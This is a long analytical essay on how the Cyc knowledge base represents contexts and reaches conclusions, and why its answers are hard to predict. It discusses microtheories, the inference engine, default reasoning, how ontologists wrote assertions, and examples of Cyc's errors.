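Lenat's proposed solution was to describe a context by its position along twelve dimensions, so that most contexts wouldn't need names. His team started with more than 100 candidates and kept merging the two most closely related. They ended up with these:

- absolute time, such as the 1920s
- type of time, such as just after eating
- absolute place, such as Paris
- type of place, such as in bed
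- culture
- sophistication and security, meaning who could understand the material and who may see it
- topic
- granularity, meaning how much detail matters
- modality, meaning who believes or wants the content to be true
- argument preference, meaning how to settle conflicts between arguments
- justification, meaning whether the content rests on proof, observation, faith and so on
- "Let's", for any other local assumptions

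The paper's summary replaces the last dimension with "anthropacity", which is how much of the human world is assumed in a context. Lenat elsewhere rejects anthropacity as a dimension.

A context about driving cars by day in rural America in the 1920s is then five settings: a topic, a type of time, a type of place, a place and a time. These settings are more informative than a #$genlMt link, which could mean that one context covers a shorter period than another, has a narrower cast of actors or contains a more accurate theory. Lenat admitted that he had been naive to rely on this one vague predicate. In *Context as a Spurious Concept* (1997), the computational linguist Graeme Hirst made a broader objection to theories, McCarthy's above all, that leave context undefined and expect the same formal treatment to suit many different tasks.

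The settings could also help a person read assertions that look false. Cyc's microtheory for United States geography contained the assertion that the contiguous United States is spatially continuous. Catalina Island belongs to those states, but sea separates it from the mainland. The assertion is acceptable in that microtheory because it covers only regions the size of a state or larger, which leaves out the island. A reader could learn of this limit from a granularity setting.

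But twelve settings are a lot to keep in mind, and with only ten values each they have a trillion combinations. Lenat didn't expect ontologists to enter most settings by hand. Cyc would guess many from the words in an assertion or copy them from related assertions. Each context would have a default for how long its assertions stay true, but a predicate could have its own default, and a single assertion could be made an exception. This saves ontologists work, but a reader may have to look in all three places to find out how long an assertion stays true.

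A context that covers a period of time can also contain contradictions. Suppose Fred owned Spot from 1945 to 1950. In a context for whatever was true at some moment in the 1940s, "Fred owns Spot" is true and so is "Fred does not own Spot". Lenat banned most inference in such contexts. A reader who doesn't know about the ban will expect Cyc to draw conclusions it won't draw.

Lenat predicted that the dimensions would "catalyze and revolutionize" both knowledge entry and inference. When Kahlert and Sullivan wrote, in 2005 or later, Cycorp had tackled only the time dimension.

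### Copeland's objections

Copeland objected to four parts of Cyc, using material that Lenat and his colleagues had published in 1990 and 1991. One was its treatment of substances, which defined gold as the set of all pieces of gold. Copeland argued that if all the gold in the universe vanished except his own gold teeth, gold would then be identical to the set of those teeth.

Copeland's second criticism was of how Cyc represented causation. Cyc recorded that X causes Y by labelling the statement "X implies Y" as "causal". But "implies" has only its logical meaning here, so the statement is true whenever Y is. Suppose Freddie's fork squashes a french fry. "Dan's foot comes down on the fry" then implies "the fry is flat", even if Dan's foot was nowhere near it. Stepping on a fry is the sort of event that can flatten it, so Copeland saw nothing in Cyc's scheme to prevent someone from labelling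 this implication "causal" too.

Copeland also attacked Guha's solution to a well-known puzzle about change. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. Guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive, so a program can conclude either that Freda is dead or that the gun became unloaded and she is still alive. Guha had Cyc choose the story with the fewest changes left unexplained by a causal statement. Cyc had a statement that shooting kills people and none about guns becoming unloaded, so it correctly concluded that Freda was dead. Copeland pointed out that the two stories tie again if someone adds that taking out the bullets unloads a gun. Cyc could then no longer settle on the correct answer, even though the added assertion is true and easy to read. Lenat did not reply to these three objections in his paper on dimensions, and neither did Kahlert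 and Sullivan in their paper.

The fourth objection concerns contradictions. When Cyc derived two conflicting conclusions, it traced them back to their premises and tried to reject a premise. If it couldn't choose one, it ranked the two arguments, for example by preferring the shorter. Copeland replied that shorter arguments are no more likely to be right, since a contradiction can lead to "the world ended ten minutes ago" in two steps. If ranking failed too, Cyc could stop and wait for a person, set aside every assertion involved, or carry on. Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum seemed to favour carrying on. They compared the knowledge base to a set of buttes, each with its own support, so that a tremor in one needn't bring down the others. "This looks like quicksand to me," Copeland wrote. He argued that conclusions from one butte would be available to all the others, and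 he asked readers to think of missile systems, since Cyc would answer yes to any question in the area affected by the contradiction.

Copeland didn't discuss microtheories, although his references include a 1992 guide to them. Microtheories answer part of this objection. A conclusion in #$DoctorMt is not available in #$RotaMt unless somebody links the two, so a contradiction between them damages neither. But a contradiction inside a microtheory reaches every microtheory that inherits from it, and one in #$BaseKB would reach them all. Kahlert and Sullivan agreed with Copeland about the effect of combining contradictory assertions. They wrote that a microtheory that inherited all three accounts of Sigurd's death "could infer arbitrary facts".

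The ranking of arguments had changed less. In Lenat's 1998 design, "prefer short arguments to long ones" was still an example of a preference. Each context could have its own set of preferences and its own rules for resolving conflicts between them, such as whether an expert's long argument beats a novice's short one. To predict the outcome, a reader would need to know which set applied.

Copeland's missile example was probably too dramatic. Neither he nor Kahlert and Sullivan reported a case in which Cyc proved something absurd from a contradiction. A misplaced assertion leading to a plausible wrong answer seems a more realistic worry, and Lenat wrote that this did happen.

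### Checking one part at a time

In Cyc's flat knowledge base of the 1980s, a new assertion could conflict with any of the others. Lenat suggested that a knowledge base with a million assertions could be divided into about a thousand contexts, or microtheories, of about a thousand assertions each. At ten seconds per assertion, a person could read one microtheory in under three hours and might notice if two of its assertions conflicted. Different people could check different microtheories.

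A query also uses everything its microtheory inherits. Cyc eventually had over 20,000 microtheories, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. A chain of 50 microtheories with a thousand assertions each would take about 140 hours to read, and a microtheory can inherit along several chains at once. Checking microtheories separately also doesn't show that they are safe to combine. There are about 200 million possible pairs, and Cyc can combine microtheories for a single query even if no one has linked them permanently.

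A program can easily follow the #$genlMt links and list every microtheory that a query can use. The list would help somebody find out why #$PayrollMt has two answers about Ana, but it is less useful for finding out why #$RotaMt has none, because it won't include the microtheory that contains the missing fact.

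## How Cyc reaches a conclusion, and why its answers are hard to predict

Choosing a microtheory determines which assertions a query can use. There may still be millions of them, and the inference engine has to find the handful that are relevant to the question, often within seconds. Cycorp's programmers spent decades making it fast enough, and much of what they did to speed it up also made Cyc's answers harder for people to predict.

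### Storing each assertion more than once

Reasoning in a language as expressive as CycL is slow, so most builders of logic-based systems use a simpler language to gain speed. Cyc's builders wanted both expressiveness and speed. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that the builders separated what Cyc knows from how it can reason efficiently. At the *epistemological level*, ontologists write assertions in CycL. At the *heuristic level*, Cyc stores the same content in other forms, each suited to one type of problem, and specialised programs called heuristic-level modules work on these forms.

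Cycorp's brochure *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) gives the example of whether dogs are at least partly tangible, meaning that they have mass and take up space. In CycL this is `(genls Dog PartiallyTangible)`. About a dozen #$genls links lead from dogs to partly tangible things, through categories such as canines, mammals and animals. Cyc works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so a module can look up the answer in one step instead of following the links one at a time.

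Cyc can use the same trick to work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Other modules are narrower. One applies the quadratic formula, another balances chemical equations, and some handle only a single predicate. Cyc had 20 modules in 1989, about a thousand by 2007 and over 1,100 by 2023. Cycorp built many of them because Cyc had solved a customer's problem correctly but too slowly. Its staff showed Cyc's reasoning to people who could solve such problems quickly, asked how they avoided all those steps, and turned their answer into a new module. They built the module for chemical equations this way.

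Anyone who reads an assertion in CycL is therefore reading a version that the engine mostly doesn't use. Cycorp says the two versions are logically equivalent, and if so, the reader hasn't misunderstood the assertion. But the heuristic level is closer to a programming language than to logic, and the modules determine which conclusions Cyc can reach in a reasonable time, so nobody can tell from the assertions which conclusions those are.

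### One query, step by step

Suppose somebody asks Cyc who is awake. The knowledge base contains the four assertions about Ana from the beginning, written here with simplified predicates:

```
(isa Ana Baker)
(genls Baker Person)
(eating Ana)
(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (eating ?X)) (awake ?X))
```

1. The query is `(awake ?WHO)`. The canonicalizer puts it into standard form and passes it to the inference harness, the part of the engine that looks for proofs.
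2. The harness looks for a stored answer and finds none, because no assertion states that anybody is awake.
3. It then looks for a rule that could supply one. The rule about eating concludes that somebody is awake, so the harness replaces the query with the rule's conditions: `(and (isa ?WHO Person) (eating ?WHO))`. Cycorp's *Inference harness*, a glossary entry, names this kind of step *transformation*.
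4. The new query has two halves, and the harness has to start with one of them. If it starts with `(isa ?WHO Person)`, it gets everybody in the knowledge base and has to check whether each of them is eating. If it starts with `(eating ?WHO)`, it gets only Ana. It estimates how many answers each half will produce and picks the second.
5. Now it only has to check whether Ana is a person. A module looks this up in the stored chains and finds that she is. Solving part of a query directly, without another rule, is *removal*.
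6. Cyc returns Ana, along with a justification that lists the rule and the three facts.

The third step was easy because only one rule could show that somebody is awake. The full knowledge base might also contain rules about driving, talking and answering the door. Each would replace the query with new conditions, and other rules might apply to those.

*Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) gives an example of how far Cyc's search can stray from the question. Suppose someone asks what smaller events make up a birthday party. Cyc has a rule about molecules that absorb light, from which it can conclude that the molecule's excitation is part of the absorption event. Because the question is also about parts of events, Cyc applies the rule and starts to reason about whether a birthday party absorbs photons. The type checks don't prevent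 this, because the rule accepts any kind of situation and a birthday party is a kind of situation.

A fruitless search won't lead Cyc to a false answer, because it will find nothing and try something else. But the search takes time, and Cyc rarely has much. The knowledge base in this study had 21.7 million assertions. Nearly 100,000 of them were rules that combine two relations to get a third, in the way that a parent's brother is an uncle.

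### Who decides what to try next

According to *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007), at least three programs manage the search. The Strategist tracks time and memory and stops the search when either runs out. The Tactician ranks the possible next steps, and the Worker carries them out. In Ana's case, the Tactician ranked finding who was eating ahead of checking who was a person.

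The standard Tactician scored each step by its type, how many answers it would probably produce, and whether it was likely to find all of them. Cyc's programmers had tuned it by hand for years. They had also given it some "Magic Wand" steps, which nearly always fail but are quick enough to be worth trying.

Another layer of rules controls the search itself, for example whether to switch from trying to prove a statement to trying to disprove it. According to Cycorp, Cyc spends roughly 90% of its time running modules, 9% deciding whether to change tactics and 1% deciding whether to change its whole strategy.

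Users can also adjust the search. Cycorp's *Inference parameter* compares the settings to "knobs and switches". There are dozens of them, according to *Cyc Architecture and API*, a technical overview of the system. Some encourage or discourage particular methods, and others limit the time, the number of answers or the depth of the search. Two people with different settings can put the same question to the same microtheory and get different results. *Cyc Architecture and API* also describes a version of the Tactician that learns from experience which paths tend to work, so a query that once ran out of time might later succeed even if the assertions haven't changed.

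### The theorem prover that Cycorp switched off

In principle, Cyc didn't need any of its modules. A general theorem prover can work directly on the CycL assertions, whatever their subject. Lenat and Marcus illustrate the method with a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? The prover has six rules:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one's child.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
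- Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The prover starts by assuming that the parent is not smiling, which is the opposite of the conclusion to be proved. It then combines statements two at a time. The first two rules together imply that people love their daughters, and combining that with the situation implies that this parent loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, the prover derives a contradiction, so the assumption must be false and the parent is smiling.

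Six rules give the prover few pairs to combine, but millions of rules give it trillions, and almost none of those pairs help answer a question. Cyc therefore used the prover only when no module could make progress.

In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that Cycorp had quietly switched off the general prover about ten years earlier, which he said the company didn't often talk about. The staff had noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out. Looking further back, they found that this had been going on for decades. Lenat reported that the only effect of switching it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

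If the prover contributed nothing to a million queries in a row, removing it probably lost Cyc few answers. But its removal changes what a person has to know to predict Cyc. With the prover on and unlimited time, a logician could have said that Cyc would eventually prove anything that followed from its assertions. Without it, Cyc finds only what some combination of modules and rules can reach. The 2021 brochure nevertheless claimed that whenever a person would infer something from a set of English statements, Cyc would infer it from the same statements in CycL. Taylor and colleagues, three of whom worked at Cycorp, had earlier written more cautiously that Cyc's inference was "not always complete", because limits on time or memory usually cut off long searches.

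### Why Cyc weighs arguments instead of numbers

The conclusion about the smiling parent isn't certain, since some parents will be crying. Early versions of Cyc dealt with uncertainty by attaching a number, called a certainty factor, to an assertion to show how confident its author was. Expert systems had long used such numbers.

Any two numbers can be compared, even when the comparison is meaningless. Suppose one ontologist gives 0.90 to the rule that people are at work during working hours, and another gives 0.91 to the rule that ill people are at home. Cyc would then conclude that Ana is at home. Yet neither ontologist had the other's rule in mind, and neither could have justified the second decimal place. As more people add more rules, more conclusions depend on accidents like this.

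Lenat's team dropped the numbers. Each assertion is now either default-true or, more rarely, true without exception. When Cyc gets a question, it collects the arguments for and against each answer, then applies further rules to decide which arguments take precedence. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. Lenat and Marcus suppose that most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque, which is an argument that he speaks Basque. The second argument takes precedence because it is more specific.

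A person can follow this easily and would probably make the same choice. But most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. With these premises, Cyc would be wrong about a typical resident because it would rank a false specific statement above a true general one.

Exceptions can also have exceptions. Teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers don't. One gym teacher might, but perhaps not while she is recovering from an operation. Each new fact reverses the answer, so a correct prediction can become wrong when somebody adds another true assertion. This can't happen in ordinary mathematics, where a new axiom never cancels an old theorem.

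Preferring the more specific argument doesn't settle every conflict. It doesn't help with Ana, because being ill is no more specific than being on shift. Other preferences, such as for recent arguments over old ones, may decide the matter. Cycorp explains that if two strong arguments remain and Cyc has no way to rank them, it accepts neither the statement nor its opposite. When a line of reasoning runs into a contradiction between distant contexts, Cyc stops pursuing it. This is more cautious than the policy Copeland had criticized, under which Cyc might carry on reasoning despite the contradiction.

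Without the numbers, readers can't tell from the label "default-true" whether a rule fails once in a thousand cases or once in five. To judge how far to trust a conclusion, they have to rely on their own knowledge of the subject.

### Tens of billions of consequences

Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions from its assertions in a single step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more steps. Cycorp's brochure puts the single-step figure in the trillions. Neither source explains where its numbers come from, and the two single-step figures differ by a factor of about a hundred. Even the lower estimate is far more conclusions than anyone could read.

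Cyc doesn't derive all of these either. It mostly works backwards from a question, as it did with Ana, though it stores some conclusions ahead of time. By 1995, according to Lenat and colleagues, it had stored millions. The rest aren't stored, but Cyc could derive them if somebody asked.

One reason there are so many is that Cyc's builders looked for rules that cover as much as possible, as they did with occupations. For example, they connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a rule that if neither of two kinds falls under the other, Cyc should assume that nothing belongs to both. Cyc can then tell Bullwinkle the Moose from Mickey Mouse without a separate assertion that no moose is a mouse. Covering every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing with separate assertions would take on the order of 100 million of them, or about 50 million if each pair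 is counted only once.

The rule is easy to read, but its effects are harder to see because Cyc uses it to draw conclusions from missing links. Suppose an ontologist adds the red fox to the classification but forgets to place it under mammals. Cyc then applies the rule and assumes that no red fox is a mammal. A reader won't find the mistake by checking the existing assertions, since each one is correct.

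Rules can also affect answers in subjects their authors never thought about. Cycorp describes a query from the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, about patients who had appendectomies "in 2016 and 2017". Read literally, this means patients who had their appendix out twice. Cyc already had a years-old rule that a physical part, once removed from an object, generally can't be removed again. From this, Cyc inferred that "and" had to mean "or".

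That is an impressive use of common sense, but the rule is doubtful for car wheels, which mechanics repeatedly take off. An ontologist working on cars might reasonably restrict it. If the new wording no longer covered organs, a hospital query could return no results, even though the rule doesn't mention hospitals.

The appendix query was typical in relying on old assertions. In *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries*, Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues (2010) measured how much of Cyc's existing knowledge the hospital's system used. They had expected some reuse, but were surprised that each query drew on hundreds of assertions that predated the project. Cyc used them to interpret the question, plan the database searches, find the answer and lay out the results. Since the people who built the system didn't foresee how many assertions a query would use, a doctor can't be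 expected to know which ones it will use.

### How reliable is a long chain?

According to Cycorp, Cyc's chains of reasoning in applications are typically hundreds or even thousands of steps long. Such a chain can fail at any default-true premise. If it relies on 100 independent premises that are each 99% reliable, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Default premises in the chain | All hold, if each is 95% reliable | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable |
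|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.004% | 37% |

The first row applies to the smiling parent example because five of its six rules can fail. The sixth, that daughters are children, has no exceptions. Lenat and Marcus call the conclusion "extremely likely", which is fair if each of the five rules is 99% reliable, but people don't smile 99% of the time when something makes them happy.

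Long chains are more reliable than the table suggests, for three reasons. First, many steps use premises with no exceptions, such as definitions and arithmetic, so they add no risk of error. Second, premises tend to fail together. If one assumption about an ordinary working day is wrong, several others probably are too, which concentrates the failures in fewer cases. Without independence, the chance that 100 premises all hold, when each is 99% likely to, could be anywhere from zero to 99%. Third, a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it fails. For example, even if Ana is not eating, she may be awake because she is driving.

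Still, a hundred-step argument can go wrong even when each step looks sensible to the person checking it, because premises that are only "usually true" aren't reliable enough for a chain that long. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge this problem with very long chains of logic. Preferring short arguments helps when Cyc has a choice, but sometimes it can find only a long one.

### The same assertions, different answers

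Sharma and colleagues separated the effect of the search from the effect of the knowledge in an experiment. They gave the engine five minutes for each of 3,748 difficult queries that Cyc's staff had written for real projects and for testing. Then they changed the order in which the engine tried things, but kept the assertions the same and all of them available.

They changed the order in two ways. For each of thousands of rules, they collected cases where the rule had worked, and a program learned from these cases what kinds of things the rule worked for. One rule about locations had worked for the University of Minnesota, which is in Minneapolis and therefore in Minnesota. The program learned that this rule was for places such as cities and states, so Cyc would try it late when a question asked about the location of a plant cell. They also fitted a statistical formula to 2.5 million examples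 from earlier searches to estimate how many answers a line of reasoning would yield.

| Subject of the queries | Number | Answered before | Answered after | Total hours before | Total hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

In the last group, Cyc answered more than 1,100 additional questions with no new assertions. Before the change, a person could have read every relevant assertion, correctly worked out that an answer followed, and still wrongly predicted what Cyc would return. The effect on ordinary questions would be much smaller, because Sharma and colleagues used only hard queries, leaving out any that Cyc could answer in a few milliseconds.

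The effect was also smaller in the earlier experiment by Taylor and colleagues, who trained small neural networks to do the Tactician's job. They scored each network by how few steps it used, with a penalty of 10,000 steps for missing a query that the standard Tactician could answer. Without the penalty, a network could have scored well by giving up quickly. On 1,648 new queries, the standard Tactician answered 13 that the learned one missed, and missed 9 that the learned one answered. So when both searches were reasonably good and the queries needed no transformations, the choice between them changed whether Cyc answered about one query in 75.

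The learned Tactician was about twice as fast on a typical query but slower on average, because it did badly on a few very long ones. It also added unreadable networks to a system made of readable statements. The networks couldn't make Cyc accept a false step, but they affected which true conclusions it reached before time ran out.

Both experiments counted answers without checking whether they were right. This matters because a search that stops early may miss an argument against a conclusion as well as one for it. If Cyc finds that Ana is on shift but runs out of time before it finds that she is ill, it could report that she is at the bakery. The user would see an unqualified answer supported by a sound argument, and would have no reason to suspect that a longer search would have changed it.

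### Easy questions and useful surprises

The answers to most everyday questions are much easier to predict than this. Cyc can tell whether Marvin Minsky is a person, or whether dogs are carnivores in the biological sense, in milliseconds and without using any rules. Lenat and Marcus ask how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. A person can expect the answer to be two without knowing which assertions Cyc will use or in what order.

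People can predict Cyc's conclusions because its builders wanted it to reach the ones that people would. The easiest way is to ignore how Cyc works and ask what is true. This works only when the relevant knowledge is in Cyc and correct. A prediction would be most useful when that knowledge is missing or wrong, but a person who relies on their own common sense gets no warning of those cases.

An unexpected conclusion from Cyc is not always a fault. People don't fault a calculator because they couldn't predict the product of two ten-digit numbers. Cycorp advertises "novel and unexpected results" as a benefit of having so much knowledge in one system, and a knowledge base that only returned what its users already knew would not be worth building.

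The comparison with a calculator is limited because Cyc's premises can have exceptions. A surprising answer may be a discovery, or it may come from a misplaced link or a default that doesn't hold, so the user needs a way to find out which. In another project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc started from correlations between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases. Many of these correlations were probably coincidences, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain led from a mutation next to a particular gene to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in the hospital's records. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of the chains passed such checks.

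## How trained staff wrote and checked the assertions

Cycorp's ontologists looked for unstated common sense by taking random pieces of text and finding places where the writer had relied on the reader to fill something in. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers take "its" to mean the horse's. With "roof" in place of "head", they take it to mean the barn's, though the grammar is the same. They can do this because they know that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns don't have heads.

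### From one sentence to several assertions

An ontologist who has noticed that horses have heads still has most of the work ahead:

1. Generalise. Nothing here depends on horses, so the ontologist looks for the broadest version that is still true by default. Lenat and Marcus suggest "animals have heads", which they call only moderately good. Starfish and clams don't have heads.
2. Write down the neighbouring facts. A horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. The head faces forward, joins the body at the top of the neck and is about a tenth of the body's size. Some of these facts generalise too. For example, anything that has a head normally has just one.
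3. Choose the constants. "Head" can mean part of an animal, the top of a nail or the person who runs a school. The ontologist has to find the constant for the first meaning, or create it.
4. Choose a microtheory. Cerberus, the guard dog of the Greek underworld, has several heads, but that belongs with the myths. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes three outside researchers, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who found that this choice can take several minutes even for a trained ontologist who knows Cyc well.
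5. Enter the assertion and test it, for instance by asking Cyc whose head was wet.

Many general statements follow the same pattern, so ontologists can write them with a *rule macro predicate*, a single predicate that stands for a whole rule. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, give this example:

`(relationAllExists ingredients Croissant Flour)`

It means that every croissant has some flour in it. They then write out the rule that it stands for:

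```
(implies
  (isa ?X Croissant)
  (ingredients ?X Flour))
```

But the long version doesn't mean the same thing. #$Flour is a collection, so this rule makes the collection of all flour an ingredient of every croissant. The rule should instead conclude that there is some particular flour that the croissant contains. Witbrock and his co-authors, who built Cyc, may have simplified the rule on purpose. If not, they mixed up kinds and individual things, as they report in the same paper that most subject-matter experts did when they tried to write assertions like this one.

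### Tools for generalising and for catching contradictions

Cycorp built software to help with the first step. Suppose an ontologist writes "different horses don't share a leg". The software helps them move up the hierarchy from "horse" towards "physical object" and from "leg" towards "physical part", and the ontologist decides where to stop. Lenat and Marcus recommend stopping at "different physical objects don't share physical parts". They would not extend the rule beyond parts, because two objects can share an owner, a price or a country of origin.

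Even their version is too general, at least as they word it. A horse and its left foreleg are different physical objects, and the hoof is part of both. The same is true of any part of a part. The original statement didn't have this problem, because no horse is part of another horse. The ontologists may have dealt with this in the CycL version, which Lenat and Marcus don't print. The English sounds right because readers imagine two separate objects. Each step up the hierarchy brings in cases that neither the author nor the reader is thinking about.

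Another tool flags existing assertions that seem to contradict the new one. Lenat and Marcus welcome this because it often shows the ontologist that the two assertions belong in different contexts, such as different years. In clear cases, Cyc can reject the new assertion altogether. For example, it rejects the assertion that Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture because of an existing assertion that no animal is a manufactured product.

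Cyc can also use information about gaps in its knowledge base. Its builders had entered most of the world's countries and recorded that the list was complete. If someone fills in a form with a country that isn't in Cyc, it's probably a typing error, but an unknown person is probably just somebody new.

All these checks compare a new assertion with what is already in the knowledge base, so they miss a false assertion that doesn't conflict with anything. Witbrock and colleagues found that many assertions were incorrect when lightly trained experts and volunteers used Cyc's forms to record terrorist attacks. A form can reject a country that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that someone has picked the wrong real country.

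### The staff

*Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) reports that Cycorp had 65 staff in 2001, about 20 of them philosophers. The company also had smaller teams of experts in subjects from theology to physics. One of the philosophers, Charles Klein, had trained in metaphysics and found the job in 1999 through an advertisement for "ontological engineers" in the quarterly *Jobs for Philosophers*. He spent his days typing in assertions about abstract concepts such as belief and answering Cyc's requests for clarification.

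Lenat's team also employed botanists and chemists, though not always for their expertise. Liu reports that Lenat wanted the botanists to encode what everybody else thinks about plants, including things that botanists consider wrong. For example, most people would say that a banana isn't a berry, but botanically it is one. Liu also quotes an anecdote in which the botanists were trying to encode botany itself, so the policy may have changed.

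Little is on record about how Cycorp trained new ontologists. A former employee, who answered questions on an online forum under the name catpolice, recalled that applicants had to be able to do first-order logic and that Lenat had to be in a good mood at the interview. They also thought Cyc would be far more attractive if people without graduate degrees in formal logic could use it.

### What an assertion costs

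Writing a rule takes about 80 minutes by the builders' estimate, but other kinds of entry are much faster:

| Task | Rate per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule, with all the work around it | 0.75 | Cyc's builders, quoted by Liu |
| Write a rule, human experts in trials | about 3 | Witbrock and colleagues |
| Review rules that a program has proposed | 20 | Witbrock and colleagues |
| Enter facts about terrorist attacks in a form | 96 | Witbrock and colleagues |
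| Review simple general statements that a program has suggested, such as that cafés sell coffee | 609, of which 414 accepted | Witbrock and colleagues |

The average cost of an assertion depends heavily on the kind of assertion. Liu calculates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. Cyc's growing knowledge may have made its builders faster. Liu's other explanation is that most of the later assertions were for particular customers, and business rules already written down are easier to encode than things nobody has put into words.

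Liu puts the cost of labour at about $100,000 per person-year, or roughly $50 an hour, so 70 cents pays for about 50 seconds of work. Lenat and Marcus write that people check every axiom by hand for correctness, generality and placement before it goes into the knowledge base. An ontologist who needs several minutes just to choose a microtheory can't do all that in 50 seconds. Lenat and Marcus also describe Cyc's tens of millions of assertions as written by hand and almost all general rules of thumb, which is hard to reconcile with the project's total labour.

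Liu's prices are rough. The whole project spent $200 million on 30 million assertions, or almost $7 each, which is higher than either price. Labour per assertion didn't fall steadily either. If everybody on the project is counted at 2,000 working hours a year, an assertion took about 12 minutes up to 1995, two hours between 1995 and 2002, and seven minutes between 2002 and 2017. Staff may have spent the years from 1995 to 2002 on programming and contracts, or Cycorp may have changed how it counted.

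### Judging a rule by reading it

Cycorp also tried having a program write the rules so that people only had to check them. The program looked for patterns in Cyc's existing facts and produced about 300 rules from ten predicates. Reviewers judged 7.5% of the rules they saw to be correct, and another 35% to need only minor editing. At 20 rules an hour, a reviewer would find one or two correct rules and seven nearly correct ones, not counting the time needed to edit them. An expert could write three rules in an hour.

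During the trial, Witbrock and colleagues found it unexpectedly difficult to decide what makes a good rule. Ontologists had been writing and evaluating rules for twenty years, but their standards were "largely implicit", and the researchers had to spell them out before reviewers could give consistent answers. They decided that a good rule has the right level of generality and makes correct predictions about new cases.

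The second standard is hard to apply just by reading a rule. Witbrock and his co-authors found rules "difficult to comprehend in the abstract", and whenever the software offered reviewers an example, they took it. The reviewers could see what a rule stated, but they wanted to see it applied before deciding whether it was true. The rules in this trial came from a program and are probably odder than a philosopher's, so the trial may exaggerate the problem. But people wrote the rule about shared parts, and seeing what is wrong with it still takes an example like the hoof.

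### A statue that survived melting

Some of Cyc's mistakes came to light only when it drew a ridiculous conclusion. Clive Thompson's *The Know-It-All Machine* (2001), a magazine article that Liu quotes, describes how Cyc apparently concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it into slag. Thompson doesn't print the assertions involved, but they must have worked roughly like this:

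1. This object is bronze.
2. This object is a statue.
3. Melting something made of bronze doesn't change what it is.

Whoever wrote the third assertion was thinking about bronze, which is still bronze when it is liquid. Anyone checking the assertion would probably also think of bronze and approve it. But the object is also a statue, and Cyc applied the assertion to the statue as well. Nobody had thought to add an assertion that a statue must roughly keep its original shape.

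A check for contradictions wouldn't have helped, because the assertion that would have contradicted the conclusion was missing. Adding it only for statues would leave the same gap for bronze bells and keys. The ontologist would have to notice that the problem affects everything that depends on its shape, and then find out which of Cyc's collections that includes.

Liu also quotes Wallich, who reported in 1991 that Cyc had concluded that everybody in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat, because everybody in the knowledge base was. The knowledge base may have contained no false assertions about this, so a reader would have had to notice that it left out people who were not his friends.

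Wallich's article has a similar story about another program. Its author had represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward", and the program also had a rule that anyone who fell into a river would drown if they couldn't swim and had no friends to rescue them. Each piece sounds reasonable alone, but from the two together the program inferred that gravity had drowned, because gravity has no arms, legs or friends.

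These mistakes are memorable and were easy to spot because they are funny. Most people would have believed Cyc if it had put the melting point of bronze fifty degrees too low. Running the system also tests only the questions that somebody thinks to ask, which can cover only a tiny fraction of what Cyc could conclude. Nobody outside Cycorp knows how many less obvious errors remain.

### Why more people didn't help

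Cyc has taken 2,000 person-years over four decades, an average of about 50 people at a time. Hiltzik reports that its teams occasionally exceeded 100 people. But when Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total productivity generally fell, not just productivity per person, according to Lenat and Marcus. They blame a lack of coherence and longer chains of reporting, among other things.

The knowledge base could become less coherent if any two ontologists use a constant such as #$AdultAnimal in different senses. Ten ontologists form 45 pairs who might disagree, 50 form 1,225, and 100 form 4,950. They can avoid some disagreements by talking, but that takes time away from writing assertions.

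In the anecdote about the botanists, the staff regularly puzzled over how to represent something, and if they couldn't agree, they asked Lenat. He would think for a while, perhaps draw some diagrams on a whiteboard, and come up with the answer. Having one person decide is a good way to keep a vocabulary consistent, but that person can settle only so many questions, and much of the reasoning stays in their head.

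The agreement seems to have been weaker by the time catpolice worked at Cycorp. The former employee describes a flat organisation in which it was often unclear who was responsible for what, and staff disagreed even about how Cyc worked. Even Lenat was sometimes confused about why a task was hard, because he misunderstood how Cyc worked. This is one person's account, but catpolice worked on the system and also praises the staff.

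### Changing what somebody else wrote

According to catpolice, each of Cyc's ontologists could start up their own copy of the knowledge base, make changes there and send them to the central copies. Things could get "hairy" when the copies became too different. Cycorp had mostly finished a tool to manage this problem, like the version-control software programmers have long used, but few of its staff adopted it. Customers also had their own branches of the knowledge base.

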